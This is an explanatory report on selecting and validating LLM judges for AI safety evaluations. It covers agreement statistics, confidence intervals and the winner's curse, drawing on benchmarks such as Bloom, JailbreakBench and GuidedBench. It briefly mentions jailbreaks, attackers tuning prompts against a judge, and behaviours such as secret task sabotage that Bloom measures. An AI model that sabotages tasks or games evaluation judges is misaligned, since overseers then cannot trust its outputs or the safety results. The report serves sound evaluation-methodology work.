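# Choosing AI evaluation metrics that match human judgement without selection bias

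## What does it mean for an evaluation metric to agree with human judgement?

A safety evaluation of an AI system estimates how often the system produces harmful outputs, such as working instructions for a weapon. Counting those outputs requires an evaluation metric, which is a rule that turns an output into a score, such as "harmful or not" or a rating from 1 to 10. Automated metrics do most of this scoring, and researchers justify them by showing that the scores agree with people's ratings of the same outputs.

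Suppose a developer has 8,000 transcripts of test conversations with a new chatbot and wants to know what share of them contain a harmful answer. Having experts read them all would be expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that medical annotation costs $500 an hour and takes five minutes per item, or about $42 a label. At that rate, labelling all 8,000 transcripts would cost about $333,000. The developer instead pays people to rate 300 transcripts, and these ratings are the human labels. An LLM judge, a large language model that scores another model's output against a written rubric, rates the other 7,700. To find out whether the judge can stand in for the human raters, the developer also runs it on the 300 labelled transcripts and calculates an agreement statistic, a single number that summarises how well the judge's scores match the human labels.

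That judge is one of many the developer could have built. The scores would change with a different underlying model, a reworded prompt, a stricter rubric, a five-point scale, a different cut-off for "harmful" or a majority vote of several judges. A variant is one complete set of these choices, and an agreement figure applies only to the variant it was measured on.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for chatbots that draw on retrieved documents, uses this arrangement. Claude Opus 4.7 served as the judge and marked 6,920 responses true or false, depending on whether they matched the benchmark's expected unsafe answer. Two annotators then labelled 100 of the responses. The judge agreed with one on 96% and the other on 95%, and the annotators agreed with each other on 97%. The judge returned an empty label for about 5% of all responses, and the researchers counted these as "false".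 This rule is also part of the variant, because treating blanks differently could have changed the score of about 350 responses.

### Percent agreement, kappa and rank correlation

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, compares judges on three widely reported statistics: the agreement rate, Cohen's kappa and correlation. Percent agreement is the simplest of them:

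percent agreement = (items on which judge and human label match) / (all items)

Percent agreement doesn't account for how easy it is to match the human labels. If people label 10 of 100 transcripts harmful, a judge that always answers "safe" agrees with them on 90 transcripts but misses all 10 harmful ones.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Write A for the observed agreement and C for the agreement expected by chance:

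κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Chance agreement, C, is the agreement expected if people and the judge each kept their own share of "harmful" verdicts but assigned them to transcripts at random. If people call a share h harmful and the judge calls a share j harmful, then C = h × j + (1 − h) × (1 − j). For the judge that always answers "safe", C is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90, the same as its observed agreement, so kappa is 0. A judge that finds 6 of the 10 harmful transcripts and raises 4 false alarms matches the labels on 6 + 86 = 92 transcripts. Both it and the people call 10% harmful, so C is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. The table adds a judge that flags more transcripts, which finds all 10 harmful ones but raises 8 false alarms.

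| Judge | Harmful found (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "safe" | 0 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Finds some | 6 | 4 | 92% | 82% | 0.56 |
| Suspicious | 10 | 8 | 92% | 76% | 0.67 |

Kappa can distinguish judges that have the same percent agreement, but it doesn't show the direction of their errors, because the formula treats the judge and the people alike. Suppose we swap their labels in the last row, so that people call 18 transcripts harmful and the judge flags 10 of those and nothing else. Kappa is still 0.67, although this judge misses eight harmful transcripts. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four LLM judges were more permissive than the stricter of the clinicians who rated the same 50 items, and it took a comparison of pass rates to show this.

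Kappa also depends on how common harm is in the sample. *RAG-Safety-Bench* reports kappas of 0.90 and 0.92 for its judge, and the arithmetic implies chance agreement of about 50%, so the two answers must have been roughly equally common. In the 100-transcript example, with 10 harmful transcripts and 10 flags, the same 96% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.78. Papers often label kappa values with words, such as "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. These labels follow a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, based only on their own opinion.

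For graded scores, plain kappa is a blunt tool, because it counts a 9 against a 10 as the same failure as a 1 against a 10. Weighted versions of kappa repair this. Many researchers turn instead to Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. Rank the n items once by human score and once by judge score, and let d be the difference between an item's two ranks. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

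which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. (With ties, tied items share their average rank, and ρ is the ordinary Pearson correlation of the ranks.) Spearman correlation leaves out the level of the scores. If people rate the harmfulness of five answers 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, then ρ is a perfect 1 while not a single score matches. With a cut-off of 6 for "harmful", people count two harmful answers and the judge none.

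Correlation with human judgement can also be measured at different levels. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) distinguishes correlations computed on individual summaries from correlations computed on whole systems, after averaging each system's scores. Averaging lets errors on single items cancel out, so a judge that ranks ten chatbots well may still score individual transcripts poorly.

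*Judge's Verdict* (2025) shows how much the choice of statistic matters. It tested 54 LLM judges, and 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 of those 36 also passed a second test, which compared their kappa with the kappa among the human annotators.

### How well do people agree with each other?

A kappa of 0.6 between a judge and a human annotator is hard to interpret without knowing how well two people agree on the same items. If two people reach 0.9, the judge is a poor replacement for a second annotator. If they also reach 0.6, replacing one of them with the judge loses little agreement, but labels this inconsistent are a problem for validating the judge. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI models, reports both kinds of agreement for six annotators who labelled 30 responses each. Its judge matched them in 86.7% of comparisons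 (κ = 0.71), and annotators who had the same items matched each other in 88.9% (κ = 0.76).

Judges can agree with people more than people agree with each other, although many researchers have treated agreement between people as a ceiling. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in reasoning models, judges and people agreed on which reasoning traces were unsafe with a kappa of 0.708, compared with 0.623 between people. For final responses, the kappas were 0.741 and 0.683.

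A judge can agree with human raters more often than the raters agree with each other. If two raters each make independent mistakes on 10% of yes-or-no items, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. A judge that is always right agrees with each rater 90% of the time, because only the rater makes mistakes.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same effect in simulations. Two simulated annotators labelled items at random, with a probability of "yes" that rose with a single feature of the item. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 of these noisy labels, tested it on 100 further items, and repeated the process 100 times. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35, because it had learnt how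 the feature affected the probability of "yes". The model still tended to do better in simulations where the annotators agreed more, with a correlation of 0.48. When the annotators relied heavily enough on a second feature that the model did not have access to, the model agreed with them less than they agreed with each other.

A judge's score above the human figure isn't necessarily a sign of error, but it doesn't prove that the judge is right either, because a judge can also score well by making the same mistakes as the raters.

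### Every agreement figure is an estimate

The developer wants to know how well the judge agrees with people on all 8,000 transcripts and has looked at 300. Another 300 would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures how much a figure typically varies from one random sample to the next. For a proportion p computed from n items it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 92% agreement on 100 transcripts, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100), or 2.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a proportion, it extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Here it runs from 87% to 97%, which includes the 90% that the judge scored by never flagging anything. With 300 transcripts the standard error falls to 1.6 points, and halving it requires four times as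 many labels.

The formula becomes unreliable when agreement is near 100%. For a judge that matches 95 of 100 labels, it gives an interval of 91% to 99%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for extreme proportions, gives 89% to 98%.

Kappa is even less certain when harm is rare, because dividing by a small 1 − C magnifies small fluctuations in agreement. For the judge that found 6 of 10 harmful transcripts, 1 − C is 0.18, and the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.14 and an interval of 0.28 to 0.83. Researchers often use a bootstrap instead to obtain such intervals. They redraw the labelled items many times with replacement, recompute kappa each time, and see how widely the results spread. Kappa is also uncertain when comparing people with each other. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the three human raters reached 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, a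 relative of Cohen's for more than two raters, with an interval of 0.47 to 0.79.

Correlations need an extra step, because a value near 1 has little room to vary upwards and plenty to vary downwards. The Fisher transformation stretches the scale:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On the new scale, the standard error of a Pearson correlation is approximately 1/√(n − 3), whatever the size of the correlation. For Spearman, Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, recommend the slightly larger √((1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3)). To get a 95% interval, one transforms the correlation, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and transforms the results back. A Spearman correlation of 0.80 on 100 transcripts becomes z = 1.10 with a standard error of 0.117, which gives an interval of 0.70 to 0.87, extending further below the estimate than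 above it. In Bonett and Wright's simulations, such intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time for correlations up to 0.9. But the simulated data were continuous, so the intervals are less accurate for ratings on a five-point scale, which have many ties.

A precise estimate of the correlation can take hundreds of labelled items. By their calculations, a 95% interval 0.1 wide requires 269 items when the Spearman correlation is about 0.8, and 746 when it is about 0.6. If the correlation is between whole systems, the sample size is the number of systems, so ten chatbots give n = 10 however many transcripts went into each average.

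All these formulas assume that the labelled items are a random sample of those the developer cares about. When they are not, the figure may be precise and still describe the wrong population. Dai and colleagues cite a study in which two types of automatic metric for the faithfulness of summaries correlated with human judgement at 0.45 to 0.59 on news but only −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical texts. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reports that results also vary between datasets for ROUGE, a family of metrics that count the word sequences shared by a generated summary and a reference. One team found ROUGE-1 the weakest of the family on news summaries, while another found that it correlated best with human judgement on a different dataset.

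In this report, "selection bias" means the error that arises when someone reports an agreement figure because it was the highest of several. Statisticians often use the term for an unrepresentative sample, which is a separate fault. A developer who fixes one judge in advance and checks it only on English transcripts, when half the users write in Hindi, has an unrepresentative sample but no selection bias in this sense. A developer who tries fifty judges on 300 randomly drawn transcripts and reports the best figure does have selection bias. Better sampling would not remove it, because the developer picked the figure after comparing all fifty judges with the human labels.

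Variants of a metric can differ enough in their agreement with human judgement to make choosing between them worthwhile. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which deals with chatbot answers to users showing signs of psychosis, compares three judge models with the same human consensus and reports all three kappas: 0.56 for Kimi, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.75 for Gemini. A developer with fifty variants will usually report only the best result, and part of that variant's lead may be luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. If all fifty figures come from the same 300 labels, the highest may overstate agreement on the other 7,700 transcripts.

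## How do developers end up with one metric out of many?

A developer can end up with fifty variants of a metric, usually without planning to, because a metric requires several separate decisions and the developer can combine any option for one decision with any option for the others.

### The choices that create variants

The developer with 8,000 transcripts has to make at least seven choices before a judge can return a verdict.

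| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Judge model | Any of several language models, in any of their versions |
| Prompt wording | Ask for a verdict alone or for reasons first; include worked examples or leave them out |
| Rubric | One general definition of "harmful", or a separate criterion for each type of harm |
| Scale | Yes or no, 1 to 5, 1 to 10 |
| Threshold | Count a transcript as harmful from a score of 5, 6 or 7 |
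| Number of samples | Score each transcript once, or five times |
| Aggregation | Average the repeated scores, or take the highest |

Suppose a developer uses one rubric, a ten-point scale and five samples per transcript, and tries every combination of five judge models, four prompts, three thresholds and two aggregation rules. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 variants. A second rubric would bring the total to 240.

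*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that label texts for social scientists. It calls the full set of reasonable combinations the configuration space. The definition also covers temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the rule that converts the model's text into a label. It excludes combinations that no sensible researcher would use, such as a prompt so badly written that the model returns nonsense.

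Trying all 120 variants costs little. The developer needs to run only 20 combinations of judge model and prompt, because changing the thresholds and aggregation rules only requires arithmetic on existing scores. With 300 labelled transcripts and five samples of each, that is 30,000 scorings. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy et al., 2026), a benchmark of how well language models support the teaching of English as a second language, reports a judge cost of about $0.003 per task. At that price the whole search would cost about $90, or $900 if long transcripts made it ten times as expensive. The 300 human labels cost $12,500 at the rate assumed earlier, but the developer can reuse them to test every new variant.

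The options can make a large difference to agreement. Edgell and colleagues tested three judge models with three prompts each and compared the verdicts with those of people who work in language education. When the prompt supplied an expert's reference answer and asked for a verdict straight away, the models reached kappas between 0.68 and 0.75. When the prompt also included worked examples and asked for a critique before the verdict, they reached only 0.52 to 0.59. Changing the prompt therefore changed kappa more than changing the model did, and a developer who assumed that reasoning always helps would have picked the worst of the three prompts.

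Some judges also give different answers when asked the same question twice. In a separate test, Edgell and colleagues ran 16 combinations of model and prompt three times each on 76 pass-or-fail criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the prompt that asked for an immediate verdict, gave the same answer all three times on every criterion. Kimi K2.5 changed its verdict on 21 of them under two of its four prompts. A judge this inconsistent will have a slightly different agreement figure on each run, so a developer who reruns it and keeps the best run is choosing among several candidates, even if no setting has changed.

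The count of 120 also leaves out drafts of the judge's prompt. A developer reads some verdicts, notices that the judge flags refusals that mention a weapon, rewrites the prompt and runs the judge again. Ten rounds of this produce ten more variants, although the developer may think of them as one prompt. If the developer checks each draft against the 300 human labels and stops when agreement looks good, they have used the labels to choose a prompt, just as they would in a formal comparison.

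Developers usually choose among candidate metrics by running them all on a small labelled sample and keeping the one that does best. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on labelling text with language models and found that this was the predominant way of validating models. Of the 85 papers that recommended using language models for this work, 48 didn't address validation at all.

### How Anthropic compared judges for Bloom

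Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an unusually clear account of one such comparison in *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). Bloom is an open-source tool that measures how often a model shows a behaviour a researcher specifies, such as encouraging a user's delusions or secretly sabotaging a task. Language models generate test scenarios and play them out with the model under test. A judge model then rates each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. Bloom's main metric, the elicitation rate, is the share of transcripts rated 7 or more.

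While they were building the tool, the researchers read transcripts, noted where the judge went wrong and revised its scaffold, which is the set of prompts and code around the judge model. They then fixed the scaffold. Only after that did they label 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and have 11 judge models score the same 40. (The appendix mentions 12 judge models. The published chart of correlations has 12 scorers, but one of them is the set of human labels, which probably explains the difference.)

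Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. Among the other models, Anthropic's announcement of the tool lists 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 0.47 for GPT-5, 0.27 for o4-mini and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B. Anthropic also used Opus 4.1 as the judge for the benchmark results it released with Bloom, which cover four behaviours in 16 models. The researchers generated three sets of 100 transcripts for each pairing of model and behaviour, so Opus 4.1 scored 19,200 transcripts.

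The labels didn't exist until the scaffold was final, so nobody could tune the prompts to match them. If the researchers had then scored the 40 transcripts with Opus 4.1 alone, the 0.86 would have been free of selection bias, however many prompts they had tried earlier.

The comparison of judge models didn't have the same protection. All eleven models scored the same 40 transcripts, and Opus 4.1's correlation of 0.86 was the highest. How much this matters depends on why Anthropic used Opus 4.1. In an experiment on the earlier stages of the tool, it was also the best of four models at drawing out unusual behaviour, and it ran every stage of the published benchmarks. If the researchers would have made it the judge whatever the correlations were, 0.86 is an ordinary estimate that happens to be the highest. If they would have switched to GPT-5 had it scored 0.90, they used the same 40 labels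 to choose the judge and to calculate the figure that justifies the choice. Gupta and colleagues don't state which applies.

Gupta and colleagues caution that Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 probably did best in part because the team had refined the prompts on those two models' mistakes. This makes the ranking a poor guide to which model is the better judge in general, since GPT-5 might have done much better with prompts refined on its own mistakes. It is less of a problem for Bloom's users if they run Opus 4.1 with the same prompts, because the refinements should help on new transcripts too. But if the team had read some of the 40 labelled transcripts while refining the prompts, the prompts could contain corrections for those particular transcripts. The correlation would then be too high for a reason unrelated to the number of judges. Gupta and colleagues don't say whether there was any overlap.

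Forty transcripts also leave a wide margin of error. Bonett and Wright's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.72 to 0.93 for Opus 4.1 and 0.54 to 0.87 for Sonnet 4.5. The overlap overstates the uncertainty about which is better, because both models scored the same transcripts and an unusually easy or hard set would have affected them alike. A test that accounts for this puts the gap at about two standard errors. That would be fair evidence of a real difference if the two judges had been chosen in advance, but it is weaker evidence because they are the top two of eleven. The gap between Opus 4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B is far too large to explain by chance.

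The 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, so each has only three or four labelled examples. The overall figure of 0.86 is therefore weak evidence of how well Opus 4.1 recognises sabotage.

As a further check, the researchers sorted the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10), which is closer to how Bloom uses them. The judge, Opus 4.1, agreed with the human labels most consistently at the two ends. The researchers read the few transcripts that one had rated low and the other high, and saw no systematic error. They also had judges score 50 transcripts five times each. The Claude models were far more consistent than GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed a score.

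In another test, the team instructed models to behave in ten unusual ways, such as flattering the user, and checked whether Bloom gave them higher elicitation rates than the same models without the instruction. It did for every behaviour except self-promotion, where the researchers read the transcripts and found that the uninstructed model promoted itself about as much. This test used no human labels, so picking the best of eleven judges on 40 labels can't have inflated the result. But the test can't replace human labels, because a judge could rank the instructed models higher and still give a 7 to transcripts that a person would give a 4.

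The appendix doesn't describe a second set of labels. Scoring a few dozen newly labelled examples with Opus 4.1 alone would have given an estimate of its agreement with the labels that was independent of its comparison with the other ten.

### How other benchmarks chose their judges

Agreement doesn't have to decide the choice by itself. Edgell and colleagues compared their nine combinations of model and prompt on 48 teaching tasks, using 326 criteria on which they also had human verdicts. They ranked the combinations by F1, a statistic that combines precision (the share of the judge's "pass" verdicts that people also passed) with recall (the share of people's "pass" verdicts that the judge found):

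F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest F1, at 0.942, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was second with 0.936. Percent agreement was 91.1% for DeepSeek and 90.2% for Sonnet, a difference of about three verdicts out of 326. Edgell and colleagues chose Sonnet, mainly because it was more stable. It gave identical verdicts in all three runs of the repeat test, while DeepSeek was consistent on 94.7% of the criteria. They also mention cost, but by their own figures DeepSeek was cheaper, at about $0.002 per task.

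The evidence on stability is limited, since the repeat test used 76 criteria from five tasks and DeepSeek fell short by four criteria. But the researchers also trusted Sonnet 4.6 because of how it marked the experts' own reference answers, which should pass nearly every criterion. With the plain prompt, Sonnet 4.6 was right on 89.9% of these verdicts and DeepSeek on 87.1%.

Choosing the runner-up instead of the top scorer reduces selection bias but doesn't remove it. Edgell and colleagues would never have chosen a combination with poor agreement, and the agreement they report for their choice is based on the same human verdicts they used to rule out the others. They had also set a minimum kappa of 0.60 for the judge, which six of the nine combinations met. A developer who sets such a minimum and then chooses among the remaining combinations on cost or stability relies less on small differences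 in agreement than one who always takes the top score.

It isn't entirely clear which agreement figure belongs to the chosen judge, Sonnet 4.6. The main text reports its kappa as 0.746, but the appendix reports 0.719 and lists 0.746 as DeepSeek's result. The two passages may define a human majority differently, but the exact match suggests that the main text mistakenly gives Sonnet 4.6, the second-best judge, the top judge's figure. The difference is small. Such mistakes are easier to make when a paper reports many variants, though reporting all of them also helps readers catch the mistakes.

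An older example comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. *JailbreakBench* (2024) compared six judges on 300 prompts and responses with human labels. A rule-based classifier agreed with the annotators on only 56.0% of them. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B both agreed on more than 90%, and the researchers chose Llama-3-70B because its weights are public, so anyone can rerun the benchmark with the same judge. Both models are long out of date, but the reasoning still applies. The researchers used human labels to rule out the weak candidates, then used a criterion unrelated to the labels to choose between two that were about equally good. Choosing whichever of the two was a fraction of a point ahead would have meant choosing mostly by chance.

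The benchmark also barred people from using the Llama-3-70B judge while developing the attacks or defences they submitted. Otherwise an attacker could have tried thousands of prompts and kept those whose responses the judge labelled harmful, whether or not they were. The agreement figure from the 300 examples wouldn't apply to responses selected this way.

Choosing one metric is much safer when the candidates differ by a lot and the sample is large. *GuidedBench* (2025), another jailbreak benchmark, had two experts label 700 responses drawn at random from 32,491, and compared their labels with those of three judge models.

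| | Agreement with expert A | Agreement with expert B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.1% | 94.9% |
| Doubao | 92.8% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| The other expert | 93.4% | 93.4% |

DeepSeek-V3 leads by more than four points with expert A and more than five with expert B. With 700 labels, the standard error of each figure is about one percentage point, so a lead that large is unlikely to be luck. The order of the other two is much less certain because less than a point separates them.

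Other studies, including *EUDAIMONIA*, give a human agreement figure for a single judge. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) studies how rewording or translating a harmful request changes a model's answer. One annotator labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge reached a kappa of 0.86 with those labels on whether the model had complied unsafely. A figure like this may come from a judge that someone built and checked once, or from the last of twenty drafts, each tested on the same labels. Readers can't tell which from the figure alone, so they need to know how many versions the researchers checked against the labels before settling on the final one.

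The benchmarks that compared several judges differ widely in how much evidence they had for each choice.

| Source | Judges or combinations compared | Human-labelled items | Agreement of the leading or chosen judge | Role of those labels in the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 11 | 40 transcripts | Spearman 0.86 | Unclear; the judge had the highest correlation |
| Edgell and colleagues | 9 | 326 criteria | Kappa 0.72 or 0.75 | Considered along with stability and cost |
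| *JailbreakBench* | 6 | 300 responses | Above 90% | Narrowed the field to two; open weights decided |
| *GuidedBench* | 3 | 700 responses | 97% and 95% | Compared all three judges with both experts |

In the first three cases, the researchers calculated the agreement figure from the same labels they used to compare the candidates. Bloom had the most candidates and the fewest labels, so luck could have raised its figure the most.

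### Choosing for agreement and choosing for a result

A developer could also choose among the 120 variants by the safety result each one produces, rather than by how well it matches human labels. In the earlier example with 100 transcripts, the three judges had almost the same percent agreement, but the one that always answered "safe" would put the share of harmful transcripts at 0%, the second at 10% and the third at 18%. A developer who wanted the chatbot to look safe could choose the first, truthfully quote 90% agreement, and announce that the tests had found no harmful answers.

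Baumann and colleagues measured how much the choice of model and prompt can change conclusions in social science. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence from a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 language models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. One hypothesis might be that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested every hypothesis once with human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, and compared the conclusions.

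Write θ* for the conclusion from the human labels and θ(φ) for the conclusion from a combination φ. "LLM hacking" is their term for any case in which θ(φ) ≠ θ*, whether or not anyone intended it. From this they derive two measures:

risk = the probability that θ(φ) ≠ θ* when φ is picked at random from the reasonable combinations

feasibility = 1 if at least one reasonable φ gives a particular wrong conclusion, and 0 otherwise

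Risk applies when a researcher picks one reasonable combination and hopes the result is right, while feasibility applies when a researcher searches for a combination that gives the desired answer.

The search nearly always succeeded. Where the human labels showed no significant difference between two groups, at least one combination produced a significant difference in 94.4% of cases. Where they did show one, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and some combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3%. Limiting the search to the seven best models reduced the first two figures to about 70% and 68%, so allowing only good judges would still leave plenty of room for manipulation.

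Researchers with no such intention also got many wrong answers. Baumann and colleagues calculate the overall risk by adding the rate of false discoveries to the rates of missed and reversed effects and dividing by two, so that hypotheses with and without a real difference count equally. GPT-4o's risk is (26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) / 2, or about 31%. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, and drawing conclusions at random would give 62.5%.

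Choosing the model that best matched a sample of human labels lowered the risk by only about four percentage points compared with using GPT-4o for everything, partly because GPT-4o was already the best match in 49% of cases. High agreement with human labels also did not guarantee a correct conclusion. On one task, some combinations with an F1 of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. This can happen when a judge's few errors fall mostly in one of the two groups. In a safety evaluation, such a judge might miss more harmful answers from one chatbot than from another and so rank the two chatbots in the wrong order.

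These rates don't carry over directly to safety evaluations. The study counts a conclusion as wrong if it falls on the other side of the significance threshold of p = 0.05, so a change from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as an error even though the evidence has hardly changed. Errors were most common near that threshold. An evaluation that reports a share of harmful answers has no such threshold, unless a developer has promised to withhold a model whose share exceeds a fixed limit. The models in the study are old, and stronger ones may make fewer mistakes, but the gains were already shrinking with size. The risk fell from 50% to 37% between the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, and only to 32% at 70 billion. Better judges would do less to prevent a deliberate search for a wrong answer, because someone who can try hundreds of combinations needs only one that produces it.

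Choosing a variant for its agreement with human labels also causes different errors from choosing it for its result. If a developer keeps the variant with the highest agreement, the agreement figure tends to be too high, but the variant may still be the best one available. Keeping the variant with the lowest harm rate is likely to make the reported harm rate too low, even though the agreement figure may be accurate. New human labels would reveal an inflated agreement figure and could show that a judge misses many harmful answers, but they wouldn't show that the developer had passed over other judges because they found more harm.

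Developers can unintentionally choose a metric because of the result it gives. If the first judge flags 18% of answers as harmful, the team will probably suspect a fault, read the flagged transcripts, find some false alarms and rewrite the judge's prompt. If it flags 2%, they may see no reason to look, even though the unflagged transcripts contain harmful answers that the judge missed. Each correction is justified, but the team only makes the ones that lower the reported harm rate.

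## Why does the best-matching variant look better than it is?

Each variant has a true agreement with human judgement, which is the agreement we would measure if people labelled every transcript the developer cares about. Its observed agreement on the 300 labelled transcripts may be higher or lower by chance. A variant is more likely to come first if its observed agreement is above its true agreement, so the winner's observed agreement is too high on average.

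*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in business decisions. Analysts estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the recommended project tends to be worth less than its estimate. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) examines the problem in machine learning, where researchers try many settings for a model and keep those that score best on a limited sample.

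### How picking the highest figure creates an error

Suppose two judges each have a true agreement of 90%, and each is equally likely to score 92% or 88% on the labelled sample. If their errors are independent, the higher of the two scores is 92% three times out of four and 88% otherwise, so it averages 91%. Taking the higher score therefore overstates the chosen judge's true agreement by one point on average.

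The same holds for any number of variants. For variant k, write

O_k = T_k + E_k

where O is the observed agreement, T is the true agreement and E is the sampling error, which averages zero over repeated samples. Call the variant with the highest observed agreement w, for winner, and the one with the highest true agreement b, for best. They may or may not be the same variant. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the winner's error can't be negative on average:

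1. O_w ≥ O_b, because w has the highest observed agreement.
2. T_w ≤ T_b, because b has the highest true agreement.
3. Therefore O_w − T_w ≥ O_b − T_b.

The right-hand side of the last line is the sampling error of b. Since b is the same variant whichever transcripts people label, its error averages zero. The winner's error is at least as large in every sample, so its average is zero or more. The proof requires each figure to be right on average before anyone makes a choice, which is exactly true of percent agreement on a random sample and approximately true of kappa and correlation. The variants don't have to be equally good, and their errors don't have to be independent.

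Calculating the size of the excess takes stronger assumptions. Suppose all K variants have the same true agreement, and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with the same standard error, SE. Each observed figure is then the true agreement plus SE times a standard normal random number, and the winner is the variant with the largest of these numbers. So

expected excess = SE × m(K)

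where m(K) is the average of the largest of K standard normal numbers.

| Number of variants, K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 50 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m(K) | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 2.25 | 2.57 |

With only one variant, there is no selection and so no excess. As K grows, m(K) rises quickly at first and then levels off. Going from one variant to four adds about one standard error to the excess, but going from 50 to 120 adds only a third of one.

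### A worked example with eleven judges

Bloom's developers compared 11 judge models on 40 labelled transcripts. Consider a hypothetical comparison of the same size in which all 11 judges have a true correlation of 0.70 with human scores, so it makes no difference which one is chosen.

The Fisher transformation turns 0.70 into z = 0.867. With 40 transcripts, the standard error of a Pearson correlation on this scale is 1/√37, or 0.164. If the judges' errors are independent, the winner's average z is

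0.867 + 1.59 × 0.164 = 1.128

which corresponds to a correlation of 0.81. A developer would report 0.81 for a judge whose true correlation is 0.70, without having made any mistake in the calculation. (Spearman correlation has a slightly larger standard error, which raises the result to about 0.82.)

Independent errors are unrealistic, because all eleven judges score the same transcripts against the same labels. If a tired rater gave five transcripts the wrong score, every accurate judge loses agreement on those five. We can split each judge's error into a part that all judges share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers all the figures together, so it has no effect on which judge wins, and it averages zero. Only the judge's own part contributes to the excess. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, the formula becomes

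expected excess = SE × √(1 − r) × m(K)

With r = 0.7, the square root is 0.55 and the winner's average z is 0.867 + 0.55 × 1.59 × 0.164 = 1.010. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, so the shared errors remove a little over a third of the inflation.

These calculations illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate the error in any published figure, so they don't show that Bloom's 0.86 is too high by 0.07 or 0.11. The judges in that comparison had correlations from 0.23 to 0.86, so they were clearly not equally good, and real differences between judges reduce the excess.

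### What makes the excess larger or smaller?

The next table applies the formula to the developer's percent agreement, assuming that every variant truly agrees with people on 80% of transcripts. It gives the approximate excess in percentage points.

| Variants tried | 300 labels, independent errors | 300 labels, errors correlated at 0.7 | 1,200 labels, independent errors | 1,200 labels, errors correlated at 0.7 |
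|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 120 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

Collecting four times as many labels halves the excess, because it halves the standard error. Cutting the number of variants from 120 to 11 reduces the excess by only about 38%.

The choice of statistic also affects how much the best variant's score is inflated, because some statistics have larger standard errors than others. The judge that found 6 of 10 harmful transcripts in a sample of 100 had a kappa of 0.56, with a standard error of about 0.14. If eleven judges all had that true kappa and their errors were correlated at 0.7, the highest observed kappa would average about 0.68. That would move the best judge from "moderate" to "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale.

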